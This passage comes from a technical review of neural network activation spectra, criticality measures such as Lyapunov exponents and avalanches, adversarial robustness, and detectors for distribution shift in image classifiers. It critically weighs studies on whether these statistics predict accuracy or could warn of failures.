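α and robustness could be correlated because both depend on something else, such as a layer's depth. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (2020) tested the link more directly by imposing a 1/n spectrum during training. They penalised any eigenvalue from the tenth onwards that deviated from a 1/n curve, with an extra penalty for eigenvalues above it. They did not know d for their images of handwritten digits, so they assumed it was large enough to put the smoothness limit at about 1.

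The researchers then tested the networks on adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same small amount, in whichever direction increases the network's error. Projected gradient descent makes such changes in smaller steps, 40 in this study, and keeps the total change to each pixel within a limit.

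In a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units, the penalty produced a spectrum close to 1/n and made the network significantly more robust to both attacks. The result held across three random seeds, and the network had seen no adversarial examples during training. Nassar and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness was far below the best available.

The penalty spread the variance over many more components than in the ordinary network, which was the more fragile of the two. On the smoothness argument alone, the ordinary network's more concentrated variance should have made its code more robust.

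In a fully connected network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units, penalising only the last hidden layer did not improve robustness, but penalising all three did. In a small convolutional network, penalising only the last hidden layer improved robustness about as much as penalising every layer.

Nassar and colleagues also whitened the second layer of the fully connected network, giving all its components equal variance. The network became more fragile, and adding the penalty to the last hidden layer did not make it robust again, even though that layer's spectrum then had a 1/n tail. A monitor that measured only the last hidden layer would therefore not have detected this fragility.

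Jacobian regularisation, a more direct method that penalises the sensitivity of the network's error to small changes in the pixels, made networks more robust to both attacks than the spectral penalty did. Their spectra did not follow 1/n, so a 1/n spectrum is not necessary for robustness. The gap was smaller on images with random noise, where convolutional networks did better with the spectral penalty. The spectral penalty always targeted an exponent of 1, so the experiment cannot show whether 1 is better than, say, 0.8 or 1.3.

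In *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum*, Kong, Margalit and colleagues (2022) found that more robust networks had spectra closer to that of the macaque visual cortex, where they estimated an exponent near 1. They based that estimate on only 166 neurons and caution that it may not have converged.

### Spectra observed in robust and fragile networks

Other studies changed how a network learns and then measured the resulting spectrum. Jiang and colleagues trained eight-layer networks with 200 units per layer on handwritten digits. Each layer had a fixed random classifier attached, which gave it a local error to learn from and its own test accuracy. The exponent, fitted to the first ten components, was below 1 in the first layer and rose with depth. Accuracy peaked at the second layer and then fell very slightly.

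When the researchers added random noise to each layer's input, deeper layers kept more of their accuracy. In the first three layers, α fell almost perfectly linearly with accuracy as the noise increased. In layers where α was above about 1, it stayed stable even under strong noise. Under FGSM attacks, α and accuracy did not always fall together.

α rose with depth, so something other than the exponent may have protected the deeper layers, even though the turning point near 1 appears to support the smoothness bound. Noise also tends to flatten a spectrum by itself, because it increases small variances proportionally more than large ones. Noise of a given strength may also be larger relative to the activity in some layers than in others.

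*Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning* (Ren, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training a network with three hidden layers of 1,000 units. Ordinary backpropagation adjusts all the layers together to reduce the error at the output. The alternative trains one layer at a time and controls the distance between classes relative to the spread within each class. The two methods reached similar accuracy on handwritten digits and on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The layer-by-layer networks were more robust to FGSM and random noise.

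Both kinds of network had spectra that followed broken power laws. (Ren and colleagues call the spectral exponent γ and use α for a ratio of distances.) The later part of the spectrum decayed more slowly in the networks trained with backpropagation, and the researchers attribute those networks' weaker robustness to this slower decay. This result fits the smoothness argument better than the single-layer result of Nassar and colleagues does. However, the new training method also controlled the distances between classes, which could improve robustness regardless of the spectrum.

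The two results could both be right if leading and later components affect robustness differently, or if robustness is greatest at some intermediate exponent. Testing this would require imposing a range of exponents on otherwise identical networks, which none of these studies did.

### α as a score for representation quality

A quality score that needs no labels would help people choose among pretrained networks and would also be a convenient warning signal. Ghosh and colleagues proposed using the closeness of α to 1, a score now called α-ReQ. They drew on a theorem about linear regression with infinitely many features, where a model that fits noisy training data perfectly can still predict well only if α = 1, with an additional logarithmic factor in the decay. They note that this condition is looser when the number of features is finite. They also showed that the time gradient descent needs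 to fit M training examples can grow as M^α, which is a reason to avoid large exponents.

To test the idea, they trained a linear classifier on the activations of each of many layers in networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On STL-10, a set of object photographs, accuracy was higher in layers with α closer to 1. The correlation between α and accuracy was −0.92 among layers with α above 1 and 0.49 among those with α below 1. On MIT67, a set of indoor scenes, the correlations were −0.67 and 0.71, although residual networks, which have shortcut connections between layers, did not fit the pattern.

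Most of these comparisons are between layers at different depths. Deeper layers usually had both higher accuracy and an exponent α closer to 1, so α may partly have measured depth.

Ghosh and colleagues also fine-tuned three pretrained versions of one network on STL-10 with 15% label noise. The two pretrained without labels lost about 3 percentage points of accuracy compared with fine-tuning on clean labels, while the one pretrained with labels lost about 7. The two more robust versions had values of the exponent α closer to 1, but three networks are too few to separate the effect of α from that of the pretraining method. The researchers also warn that α may not reflect generalisation in poorly trained models, where a warning signal would be most useful.

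Arputharaj and colleagues compared finished models instead of layers. For each of the 260 models, they trained a linear classifier on the final representation for each of six main data sets, then checked how well several label-free scores ranked the models by accuracy. These included two simpler summaries of the spectrum:

- **Effective rank**, or RankMe, measures how many directions the activity uses. It is the exponential of the entropy of the singular values (for centred data, proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues) after scaling them to sum to 1.
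- **NE-Sum** is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue.

They also tested intrinsic dimension, which estimates how many numbers are needed to describe a point's position on a possibly curved surface. It uses only the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, not the spectrum.

The table gives the rank correlation of each score with accuracy, and "ns" marks values that are not statistically significant.

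| Data set | Distance of α from 1 | Effective rank | NE-Sum | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.09 ns | 0.24 | 0.23 | −0.60 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.10 ns | −0.63 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | −0.03 ns | 0.38 | 0.41 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 (flowers) | 0.32 | 0.09 ns | 0.41 | −0.76 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 0.10 ns | 0.46 | 0.30 | −0.18 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.30 | 0.42 | −0.26 | −0.21 |

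The three significant values in the α column are all positive, so on those data sets the models with α further from 1 tended to be more accurate. The values would be negative if an exponent near 1 indicated a good representation. On CIFAR-100, ImageNet and Places-365, accuracy also fell as α rose towards 1 among models with α below 1. Arputharaj and colleagues judged the score unstable and dropped it from their more detailed analyses, so they did not test whether it works within a single family of models.

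Effective rank did better than α, with significant correlations in the expected direction on five of the six data sets. Within four model families analysed separately, it was a significant predictor in 23 of 24 combinations of family and data set, with correlations from 0.36 to 0.94. But effective rank tends to increase with the number of dimensions, and larger models in a family usually have more dimensions. When the researchers divided effective rank by the number of dimensions, the correlation was significant and positive in only one of the 24 combinations. Much of effective rank's success may therefore come from its correlation with model size.

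Intrinsic dimension was the most consistent score, with lower values for more accurate models. Its relationship with accuracy remained significant on five of the six data sets after correcting for the number of parameters, but it did not predict accuracy among residual networks on four of the data sets. The comparison covers only classification accuracy, not resistance to adversarial attack.

### Power laws inherited from the data

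An exponent near 1 can come from the inputs rather than from anything the network has learned. Paquette and colleagues proved this for a single layer with random weights. Suppose that the inputs follow a multivariate bell curve and have a power-law spectrum with α above 1, and that the activation function is a polynomial of degree p. For most ranks j, the j-th eigenvalue of the layer's output is then of order

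[(ln(j + 1))^(p − 1) / j]^α.

The output has the same exponent as the input, apart from a slowly changing logarithmic factor that makes the fitted slope somewhat flatter.

In experiments beyond the theorem's scope, Paquette and colleagues tracked the spectrum of CIFAR-10 through several layers of untrained and trained networks. The spectrum of the images themselves had an exponent of 1.35. Every layer of every network had a spectrum close to a power law over the same fit window.

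| Network | α when untrained | α in the last layer after training | Lowest α in an intermediate layer after training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, ReLU | 0.95 (last layer) | 1.53 | 0.89 | 58% |
| Convolutional | 1.05 (last layer) | 1.46 | 0.56 | 87% |
| Residual | 1.13 to 1.34 (all layers) | 1.40 | 0.33 | 84% |

The untrained convolutional network's last layer had an exponent closer to 1 than the last layer of any trained network, so ranking networks by closeness to 1 would have put an untrained one first. Architecture also had a large effect on the exponent. Adding layer normalisation, which standardises the activations for each input, lowered the untrained fully connected network's exponent from 0.95 to 0.70.

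Training flattened the spectrum in intermediate layers and steepened it in the last one. The difference in α between a trained network and an untrained one of the same design is therefore more informative than α alone, provided both measurements use the same inputs and fit window.

The 1/n spectrum in mice persisted with whitened images, so inheritance does not fully explain it. An experimenter can run the same check on an artificial network by whitening its inputs and measuring α again. But whitening leaves edges and other complex structure in the images, so an exponent that survives it could still depend on the data. In a related test, Ren and colleagues destroyed the spatial structure of the images while keeping their overall statistics the same, and the broken power law changed.

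## Signal growth across layers and accuracy

Branching ratios, Lyapunov exponents and avalanches describe how a signal changes from one layer to the next, whereas an activation spectrum describes a single layer. A deep network's output barely depends on its input if every layer weakens the signal, while tiny differences between inputs can become large if every layer amplifies it. The critical point lies between these two regimes, and several recent studies link closeness to it with accuracy or with whether a network can be trained.

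### Measuring growth

For a whole network, the branching ratio is average output activity divided by average input activity, where activity usually means the absolute value of each unit. The Lyapunov exponent concerns differences instead. It comes from the Jacobian, a matrix that records how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. The Jacobian's largest singular value, Λ, is the factor by which the network stretches a tiny change in its most sensitive direction. For a network with L layers, the exponent is

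λ = (ln Λ) / L.

This is a finite-time exponent, because a true Lyapunov exponent is a limit over infinitely many steps. The finite-time exponent generally differs between inputs. As *Competing nonlinearities, criticality, and order-to-chaos transition in deep networks* (2026) explains, a small change grows by a factor of about e to the power λL, so even a small exponent matters in a deep network. The table shows the effect of multiplying the signal, and any small change in it, by the same factor at each of 100 layers.

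| Factor per layer | Signal after 100 layers | Lyapunov exponent | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.006 | −0.051 | Subcritical |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Critical |
| 1.05 | 131.5 | 0.049 | Supercritical |

The two measures agree in this example, but they can disagree. A network that gives the same output for every image can have a branching ratio of 1, even though changing the input has no effect and Λ is zero.

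Neither measure is closely related to S(E), which describes how often each pattern occurs within one layer. Suppose the three networks in the table are copies of one ReLU network without biases, except that every weight is 5% smaller in the first and 5% larger in the third. Rescaling the weights changes the size of each unit's input but not its sign, so all three networks have the same on-off states in every layer and the same entropy curves. They also give every image the same label, because all the outputs for an image are scaled by the same factor. The exponent can therefore change from negative to positive without any change in accuracy.

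### Eighty ImageNet models

Vock and Meisel (2025), in *Critical dynamics governs deep learning*, provide the broadest evidence that more accurate networks are closer to critical. They measured the branching ratio, Lyapunov exponent and ImageNet accuracy of 80 pretrained image classifiers from Torchvision, a public model library. Every network had a positive exponent, and those with exponents closer to zero, or branching ratios closer to 1, were more accurate. Newer networks were also closer to critical. Publication date had a rank correlation of −0.46 with the exponent and −0.37 with the branching ratio's distance from 1.

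Vock and Meisel then compared these measures with two measures of size, the number of parameters and the number of modules. They used mixed models, here regressions that give each of 21 architecture families its own baseline accuracy. The two dynamical measures, alone or together, explained 32% to 50% of the variance in accuracy, compared with 7% to 20% for the size measures. All four together explained just over 60%, and that regression also scored best after a penalty for extra terms, so the dynamical measures add to a prediction based on size.

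It is much less clear that their contribution reflects criticality. The regressions contain no term for publication year, and newer models differ from older ones in many ways besides signal growth. Year had a rank correlation of 0.72 with accuracy and −0.46 with the exponent. If accuracy and the exponent were related only through year, their correlation would still be roughly 0.72 × −0.46, or −0.33.

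The effect of dynamics is also hard to separate from the effect of design, because the 80 models are spread over 21 architecture families, an average of fewer than four per family. Once each family had its own baseline, the regressions explained more than 87% of the variance, including those that contained only size measures. The choice of family can therefore explain much of the variance that dynamics explains.

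Because the exponent's definition divides by depth, a deeper network can look closer to critical even if it stretches a small change by the same total amount. A network with Λ = 100 has an exponent of 0.23 if it has 20 layers and 0.03 if it has 150. This is a realistic concern, because Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023), in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, found that λL levelled off at decision boundaries as they trained deeper networks on a simple two-class problem. A network has to turn the gap between neighbouring examples of different classes into a difference of about 1 at the output, and the total stretch this requires doesn't depend on the number of layers. Vock and Meisel partly answer this objection by showing that Λ, before division by depth, also falls as accuracy rises.

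That result may have a simpler explanation: less sensitive networks generalise better. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) had already examined this in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, using thousands of fully connected image classifiers, nearly all with 100% training accuracy. Networks with a smaller average Jacobian norm near the test images, meaning lower sensitivity, tended to generalise better. Training on random labels, which forces a network to memorise, made the norm larger. This explanation gives no special role to an exponent of zero. All 80 ImageNet models had positive exponents, so those closer to zero were also less sensitive, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. An accurate network with a clearly negative exponent, or a poor one at exactly zero, would help to separate them.

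Comparing training recipes avoids some of these problems. Torchvision offers two sets of weights for many of its architectures, one that reproduces the original paper and one from an improved recipe introduced in 2021. The new weights raised accuracy by a median of 2.81 percentage points, and in most models they also lowered Λ and brought the branching ratio closer to 1. Family and depth are identical within each pair, so they cannot explain the change. But the change in Λ varied widely between models, with a median of −0.27 and an interquartile range of 17.7.

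The recipe is a likely cause of both changes. It includes label smoothing, which trains a network to give slightly less confident answers. Less confident answers usually mean smaller differences between the raw class scores, known as logits, and that tends to lower Λ whatever happens in the layers below. Similarly, dividing the final layer's weights and biases by a constant greater than one lowers the exponent and the branching ratio without changing any predicted label. Repeating the comparison with all logits rescaled to the same typical size would show how much of the correlation comes from confidence.

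### Pushing the exponent towards zero

Vock and Meisel also changed the exponent directly. They trained a network with two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 500 units, on MNIST, and added a penalty proportional to

(λ − λ₀)²,

where λ₀ is a target value. Under ordinary training the exponent stayed positive. With a target of zero it stayed near zero, and test accuracy was significantly higher for all four methods of setting the initial weights. The researchers also tried targets of −0.2 and 0.2 and a wide range of penalty strengths. Accuracy was highest with the exponent near zero and a fairly weak penalty. They have since applied the same penalty to networks that learn a series of tasks and to image generators trained on their own output.

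This is better evidence than the 80-model comparison, because the networks differed only in the penalty. If the simpler explanation were right and lower sensitivity were always better, the negative target should have helped further by pushing the exponent below zero. Still, the penalty closely resembles Jacobian regularisation, which made networks more robust to attack in Nassar and colleagues' experiments. In a network this shallow, the exponent is little more than log Λ divided by two or three. A moderate limit on sensitivity might improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to criticality, while too strict a limit might prevent the network from separating the digits. Comparing the penalty with an equally strong Jacobian penalty would test this, as would repeating the experiment in a network with dozens of layers.

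The same researchers found the opposite relationship in a later experiment. In *Adaptive self-organized criticality in deep neural networks*, Vock and Meisel (2026) replaced the penalty with a local rule inspired by living neurons. The rule strengthens some of a unit's incoming connections if that unit's output varies little from one image to another, and weakens some of them if it varies a lot. Although the rule uses no information about the network as a whole, networks with nine hidden layers all settled at a branching ratio of 1 and an exponent of zero, whether their signals initially died out or grew.

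The researchers then alternated this rule with ordinary gradient descent on MNIST. Gradient descent alone pushed the exponent further and further above zero and produced the most accurate network. Larger steps of the local rule kept the exponent closer to zero and lowered accuracy.

Vock and Meisel attribute the loss to a conflict between the two kinds of update, which usually moved the weights in different and slightly opposed directions. This is plausible, since the local rule ignores the labels and could damage what the network has learned, so the experiment does not show that criticality is harmful. But an exponent near zero is not a reliable sign of a good network, since ranking these networks by closeness to zero would have almost exactly reversed their ranking by accuracy.

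### Avalanches in untrained networks

Researchers who study avalanches in deep networks treat each layer as a moment in time. *Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (Ghavasieh, Vila-Miñana and colleagues, 2026) measures signal strength in each layer and uses the input's strength as the threshold. An avalanche's duration is the number of layers the signal crosses before it first falls below the threshold. Its size is the total excess above the threshold in those layers, multiplied by the square root of the layer's width. If an input of strength 0.10 produces strengths of 0.12, 0.15, 0.11 and 0.09 in the next four layers, the avalanche has a duration of 3 and a total excess of 0.08.

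The main results come from untrained, fully connected networks with random weights. The networks had 3,000 layers and between 25 and 1,000 units per layer, and the researchers collected about four million avalanches at each width. Avalanche sizes and durations followed power laws, with exponents that approached 1.34 and 1.53 respectively as width increased. These are close to the values for Barkhausen noise, the crackling of a magnet as its magnetisation changes in small jumps. The networks also satisfied the crackling relation, which links the size and duration exponents to how average size grows with duration. At a width of 1,000, the relation gave a predicted growth exponent of 1.59. A direct fit gave 1.53, and rescaling avalanches of different durations onto a common shape gave 1.58 ± 0.11.

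The researchers set the networks slightly above the theoretical critical point to allow for their finite width, and chose the exact offset by looking for the straightest distributions on logarithmic axes. This choice makes the power laws less surprising, so the agreement between the exponents is more informative than the straightness of the lines.

Even that agreement has a simple explanation. Caesar (2026), in *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks*, treats the logarithm of the distance between two inputs as a random walk. Each random layer multiplies the distance by a slightly different factor, which adds a random step to its logarithm. At the critical point the steps have no upward or downward trend, and an avalanche is simply the time that the walk spends above its starting value. The chance that a walk of this kind is still above its start after n steps falls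 as n to the power −1/2, which gives a duration exponent of 3/2. A walk that lasts D steps typically rises by about the square root of D, so its total size grows as D to the power 3/2. Together these give a size exponent of 4/3, and the crackling relation holds automatically because

(3/2 − 1) / (4/3 − 1) = 3/2.

Ghavasieh (2025), in *Tuning Universality in Deep Neural Networks*, obtained the same exponents for signal strength and showed that they depend on the activation function. With tanh, the random variation from layer to layer is proportional to the signal, so the logarithm of the signal follows a random walk. Ghavasieh also designed an activation function for which the variation is proportional to the square root of the signal when the signal is weak. With this function, the exponents for avalanche size and duration were about 3/2 and 2, and average size grew as the square of duration.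 Two untrained random networks can therefore have quite different avalanche exponents. Comparing the exponents of trained networks makes sense only if their activation functions are the same.

Ghavasieh and colleagues also examined three residual networks, again untrained, with 18, 50 and 152 layers. They used a separate threshold for each operation because normalisation steps repeatedly reset the signal's strength. The power laws were less clear than in the simpler networks, and the exponents were closer to the second set.

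### Which random networks can learn

To link avalanches with learning, Ghavasieh and colleagues trained fully connected networks with 300 layers of 300 units on MNIST. They varied the variance of the initial weights, which controls how strongly each layer passes on its signal, and the variance of the initial biases, which controls how much activity each layer adds regardless of the input. After ten passes through 25,600 images, only networks initialised within a limited range of these variances had learned to classify the digits. The range narrowed as the bias variance grew, and at a bias variance of about 0.006 no weight variance worked. The range also narrowed with depth and widened with the number of units per layer.

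Standard theory places the edge of chaos along a curve in this two-dimensional space, but much of that curve lay outside the region where the networks could learn. Susceptibility, which measures how quickly average avalanche size changes as the weight variance increases, was a better guide to that region. Large biases blur the transition, as an external magnetic field does in a magnet, so the peak in susceptibility becomes lower and moves away from the edge of chaos. The position of the peak correlated with the point where learning became possible, at 0.98 on MNIST and 0.99 on CIFAR-10. The height of the peak, on a logarithmic scale, correlated with the width of the trainable range, at 0.83 on MNIST and 0.58 on CIFAR-10.

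The first pair of correlations is less impressive than it looks, because both positions move towards larger weight variances as the bias variance increases, and any two quantities that move together like this will be strongly correlated. The more useful finding is that the peak lies close to where learning begins.

Ghavasieh and colleagues measured accuracy only on the training images, so their experiment shows which networks can learn but not which ones generalise, which matters more for a warning signal. Susceptibility also can't be measured on a single finished model, because the measurement requires many random networks with slightly different weight variances. The researchers do not expect trained networks to stay near the critical point, because a task introduces its own preferred scales. This seems to conflict with Vock and Meisel's claim that progress in image classification has brought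 trained networks closer to criticality.

Caesar's experiments included test accuracy, and suggest that starting in roughly the right region matters far more than starting exactly at the critical point. The standard edge of chaos is based on the average distance between two inputs, which can be misleading in a network of finite width. Suppose each layer multiplies the distance by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average over many networks stays constant because the distance grows unusually large in a few of them, but in a typical network it falls by 1% every two layers, and after 100 layers it is about 60% of its original value. The critical point for a typical network is therefore at a slightly larger weight variance than the standard theory gives.

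The table shows how tanh networks with 96 layers of 64 units performed on MNIST after two passes through the training images. Each figure is an average over 100 networks.

| Starting point | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| PyTorch's default weights, far below the critical point | 11.4% |
| LeCun's rule, at the zero-bias end of the standard edge of chaos | 71.3% |
| A chosen point further along the standard edge of chaos | 89.3% |
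| The same point, corrected for finite width | 90.3% |

Networks with the default weights performed at chance level. The correction for finite width made no measurable difference to accuracy, since the gap of 0.9 points is smaller than its uncertainty of 1.2 points. The two uncorrected settings on the edge of chaos differed in accuracy by 18 points. Distance from the critical line cannot explain this gap, because both settings are critical under standard theory. Part of the gap comes from a different scaling of the first layer.

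### Sensitivity and adversarial attacks

The Lyapunov exponent and robustness are linked partly by definition, because adversarial attacks exploit the same sensitivity that the exponent measures. *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs* (2026) makes this point and reports that penalising large exponents improved adversarial robustness in neural ODEs, which are networks whose layers form a continuous flow. The penalty is useful for training, but this result is not independent evidence that criticality protects a network.

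Whether an attack succeeds also depends on the margin, which is how far the network's output is from a different decision. For a classifier with two classes, Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026), in *Dynamics to decision*, estimate the smallest input change that alters the decision as the size of the logit divided by its sensitivity to the input. A network with a logit of 5 and a sensitivity of 10 can withstand a change of about 0.5. One with a logit of 0.5 and a sensitivity of 2 can withstand only about 0.25, although its exponent is lower. *Neural Expansion* (2026) proves a related guarantee for several classes, in which the safe distance grows with the margin and shrinks as the largest singular value increases. In the three rescaled ReLU networks, margin and sensitivity change by the same factor, so all three are equally easy to attack.

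The exponent also depends on the training objective and on where in the network it is measured. Panahi and colleagues proved that two ideal classifiers can have the same decision boundary but different patterns of sensitivity. For two bell-shaped classes, training with squared error makes the logit most sensitive at the boundary, while training with cross-entropy makes it equally sensitive everywhere. A hidden layer can also stretch inputs in directions that the final layer ignores. At one point in one of their examples, the hidden layer stretched a small change by a factor of 2.04, but the factor for the part that affected the decision was only 0.42.

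Averages hide the directions that an attacker would choose. Suppose a network with 784 inputs stretches changes tenfold in one direction and shrinks them to a tenth in the other 783. A random change shrinks to about 37% of its size, but an attacker can pick the one direction that grows. The branching ratio and the average Jacobian norm used by Novak and colleagues both miss that direction. The Lyapunov exponent does better because it uses the largest singular value, but it only covers very small changes at the inputs tested.

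Averaging the exponent over inputs creates a similar problem because, as Storm and colleagues point out, the average can be zero while some inputs have large positive exponents. In their MNIST network, which had 16 layers of 20 units, most digits had small or negative exponents, and the large values lay near the boundaries between classes. When they gradually altered an image of a 9 until the network classified it as a 4, the exponent started low, rose near the boundary and then fell again, so its value at the original image was a poor guide to how sensitive the network would be to later changes. However, the network made more errors on test images with larger exponents, although this pattern faded in wider networks. The exponent is therefore more promising for flagging individual inputs than for scoring a whole network, at least when the network is narrow.

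Moderate growth in every layer does not rule out fragility either. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied random convolutional networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. With high probability, no layer stretches its input by more than a constant factor. Yet a single step of gradient descent usually finds an adversarial example whose distance from the input is about the input's length divided by the square root of the number of input components. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, this is roughly 0.3% of the image's length. The output and its sensitivity are both moderate in size, but the input is very long because it has so many components, so a step that is tiny compared with the image is enough to change the sign of the output.

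Soleymani (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that the worst-case sensitivity of a network with normalisation layers can grow exponentially with depth, even if no weight matrix stretches its input. Normalisation rescales activity to a standard size, so it can amplify a component that the weights have left small. Checking the weights layer by layer would miss this growth. Computing the Jacobian of the whole network would include it, but only at the inputs tested.

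## Distribution shift, repeated retraining and damaged networks

Most of the studies so far measured a network once, on the kind of data it was trained on. A warning signal has to work later, while the network is in use. It could be used to detect changes in the inputs, detect changes in the network, or predict worse answers, but these can occur separately. A brighter lamp above a factory camera changes the inputs, but a classifier may sort the parts as well as before. Fine-tuning changes the network and usually improves its answers on the new task. If a bank changes its definition of a risky loan, its classifier starts giving wrong answers even though the applications and the network have not changed. No activation statistic could detect this, because the activations would be identical.

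### A sudden change of stimulus

Tkačik and colleagues predicted that a sudden change of stimulus would push the population of retinal cells away from the critical state until the cells adapted. Measurements made only before the change and after adaptation would miss this temporary shift.

A direct test would be difficult because entropy curves need a lot of data. The fish film gave about 285,000 time bins of 20 milliseconds. If the population stayed away from the critical state for one second after each change, an experimenter would need about 5,700 changes to collect that many bins away from the critical state.

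In the closest experiment, Clawson, Wright and colleagues (2017) instead measured avalanches in the visual cortex of 14 turtles, using whole brains with the eyes still attached (*Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination*). They switched the view from darkness to a film, and repeated this 80 times. In the first second after the switch, many avalanches were very large and often spanned the whole recording area, which theory does not predict at a critical point. Between two and five seconds after the switch, avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of about 1.8. In a computer model, connections that weaken temporarily with heavy use were enough to reproduce the change.

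This looks like the predicted departure and return, though in different tissue and with a different statistic. Switching from darkness to a film greatly increases the total input as well as changing its statistics, so the experiment does not cleanly test the retina prediction. The comparison that showed almost no deviation after adaptation is also partly circular, because it compared the fifth second with a baseline that included the fifth second.

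In the turtle experiment, the state nearer to criticality, reached after adaptation, was worse for detecting the film but better for telling shades of red apart. The cortex's activity in the first second gave 0.9 bits of information, out of a possible 1, about whether the film was on. After adaptation it gave 0.7 bits. When Clawson and colleagues added a dot in one of four shades of red, activity gave essentially no information about the shade in the first second and 0.2 bits, out of a possible 2, after adaptation.

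Once the retina has adapted, its specific heat may barely change even when the input changes greatly. Ioffe and Berry (2017), in *The structured ‘low temperature’ phase of the retinal population code*, showed a salamander retina the same film in bright light and in light 1,000 times dimmer, which switched the retina from relying on cones to relying on rods. Most cells fired more in the bright light, and the correlations between many pairs of cells changed by five to ten times their measurement error. Yet the specific heat peaks for the two light levels were more alike in larger groups of cells. Two different natural films also gave similar specific heat curves, while a random checkerboard gave a more spread-out one.

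These results fit the idea that adaptation restores a particular state, but they also fit a simpler account in which specific heat mainly follows the overall level of correlation. The spread of correlations was roughly the same in both lighting conditions, and correlations were weaker under the checkerboard. Ioffe and Berry doubt that the retina needs fine tuning. When they scaled down the correlations in a pairwise model, similar peaks persisted until the correlations fell to about a quarter of their measured strength.

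### Why a frozen network does not recover

A deployed network's weights are usually fixed. In an ordinary feed-forward classifier, the activations for an image depend only on that image. If the stream of images changes, the activation statistics may change at once, and nothing in the network will bring them back. (Some systems do adapt in use, for example by updating the averages in their normalisation layers. A language model's activations also depend on the earlier tokens in the text, but its weights stay the same.)

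Many complex systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, an effect called critical slowing down. *Early warning signals for loss of control* (van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses this effect to monitor engineered feedback systems that may be damaged, without needing an accurate model of the system. Warning signals based on recovery do not carry over to a frozen classifier, because it handles each image separately and has no recovery to time. The method could, however, apply to the feedback loop formed by a drone and the network that steers it.

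The local rule that Vock and Meisel used to bring networks to an exponent of zero could give an artificial network something like adaptation. The rule compares each unit's activity with the average activity of the input layer, so its target moves when the inputs change. But they adapted their networks only to MNIST digits and did not test how they respond to a sudden shift.

A monitor could appear to show a departure and return even if the network did not adapt. Suppose that 1,000 independent units are each active for 10% of the old inputs and 20% of the new ones, and that the monitor computes specific heat over a sliding window of recent inputs. The specific heat is 0.43 before the change and 0.31 after it. When the window holds equal numbers of old and new inputs, it is about 8, because whether an input is old or new acts as a latent variable. The reading would rise sharply and then fall,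 much as in the retina prediction.

Harmless changes in the inputs can also have large effects on specific heat. If a classifier that normally sees ten kinds of object temporarily sees only one, differences between classes no longer contribute to the correlations between units. Specific heat could then fall sharply while accuracy on that kind of object stays the same. A mixture of bright and dark images could also raise specific heat without doing any harm.

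### Detectors that a new signal would have to beat

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study that used the entropy curve or specific heat to detect distribution shift. The nearest measurement is in *Softmax-Free Attention in Spiking Transformers as Zero-Temperature Two-Level Systems* (2026), which uses heat capacity to find the temperature at which units in trained networks freeze into a fixed response. In a network whose units communicate by brief pulses, the heat capacity of the neurons peaked at T = 0.32 and that of the attention links at T = 0.08. The researchers calculated heat capacity for each unit separately and then averaged the results, so their measurement excludes the correlations between units that drive the growth of specific heat in the retina.

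Many other methods already detect unfamiliar inputs from activations. Most give each input a score and flag it if the score crosses a threshold. Some use the layer's covariance matrix, which also gives the activation spectrum. The Mahalanobis distance, for example, measures how far an input's activations lie from the nearest class average, relative to the usual spread in that direction. ViM measures how much of the activity lies outside the leading principal components and combines this with the logits. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compares more than a dozen scores of these and other kinds.

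Another group of detectors changes the activations just before the final layer, then computes a score from the resulting logits. This is often the energy score, which is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits and is unrelated to the energy E of a state. ReAct caps unusually large activations. SCALE multiplies all the activations by a factor that depends on the largest ones' share of the total. ASH-S applies a similar factor but also sets the smaller activations to zero.

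*Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) introduced a simpler method, RAS. It sorts the activations for each of many familiar inputs by size and averages the sorted lists to get a reference profile. For a new input, RAS replaces the largest activation with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second largest, and so on. This keeps the order of the units but gives every input the same set of activation values. Unlike most competing methods, RAS has no settings to tune.

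The table shows results for networks trained on ImageNet. The unfamiliar images ranged from objects similar to those in ImageNet to pictures of textures. Each figure is the AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random familiar image as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Detector | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score alone | 84.0% | 76.8% | 59.4% | 72.4% |
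| ReAct | 87.2% | 84.3% | 80.9% | 79.1% |
| ASH-S | 89.7% | 56.2% | 26.9% | 22.7% |
| SCALE | 90.4% | 59.1% | 65.2% | 68.6% |
| RAS | 86.6% | 83.8% | 84.9% | 81.5% |

SCALE was best on ResNet-50, a ReLU network, but did much worse on the other three networks, whose activations can be negative. Negative activations can make the total very small or negative, which distorts the scaling factor. ASH-S has the same problem, and on two networks it ranked unfamiliar images as more familiar than the familiar ones. RAS had the highest AUROC in five of the eight combinations of data set and network that Guglielmo and Masana tested, even though they had tuned the rival methods. A new signal should therefore be compared with both RAS and the best method for each network, and a test on ResNet-50 alone would be weak evidence of how well it works on newer designs.

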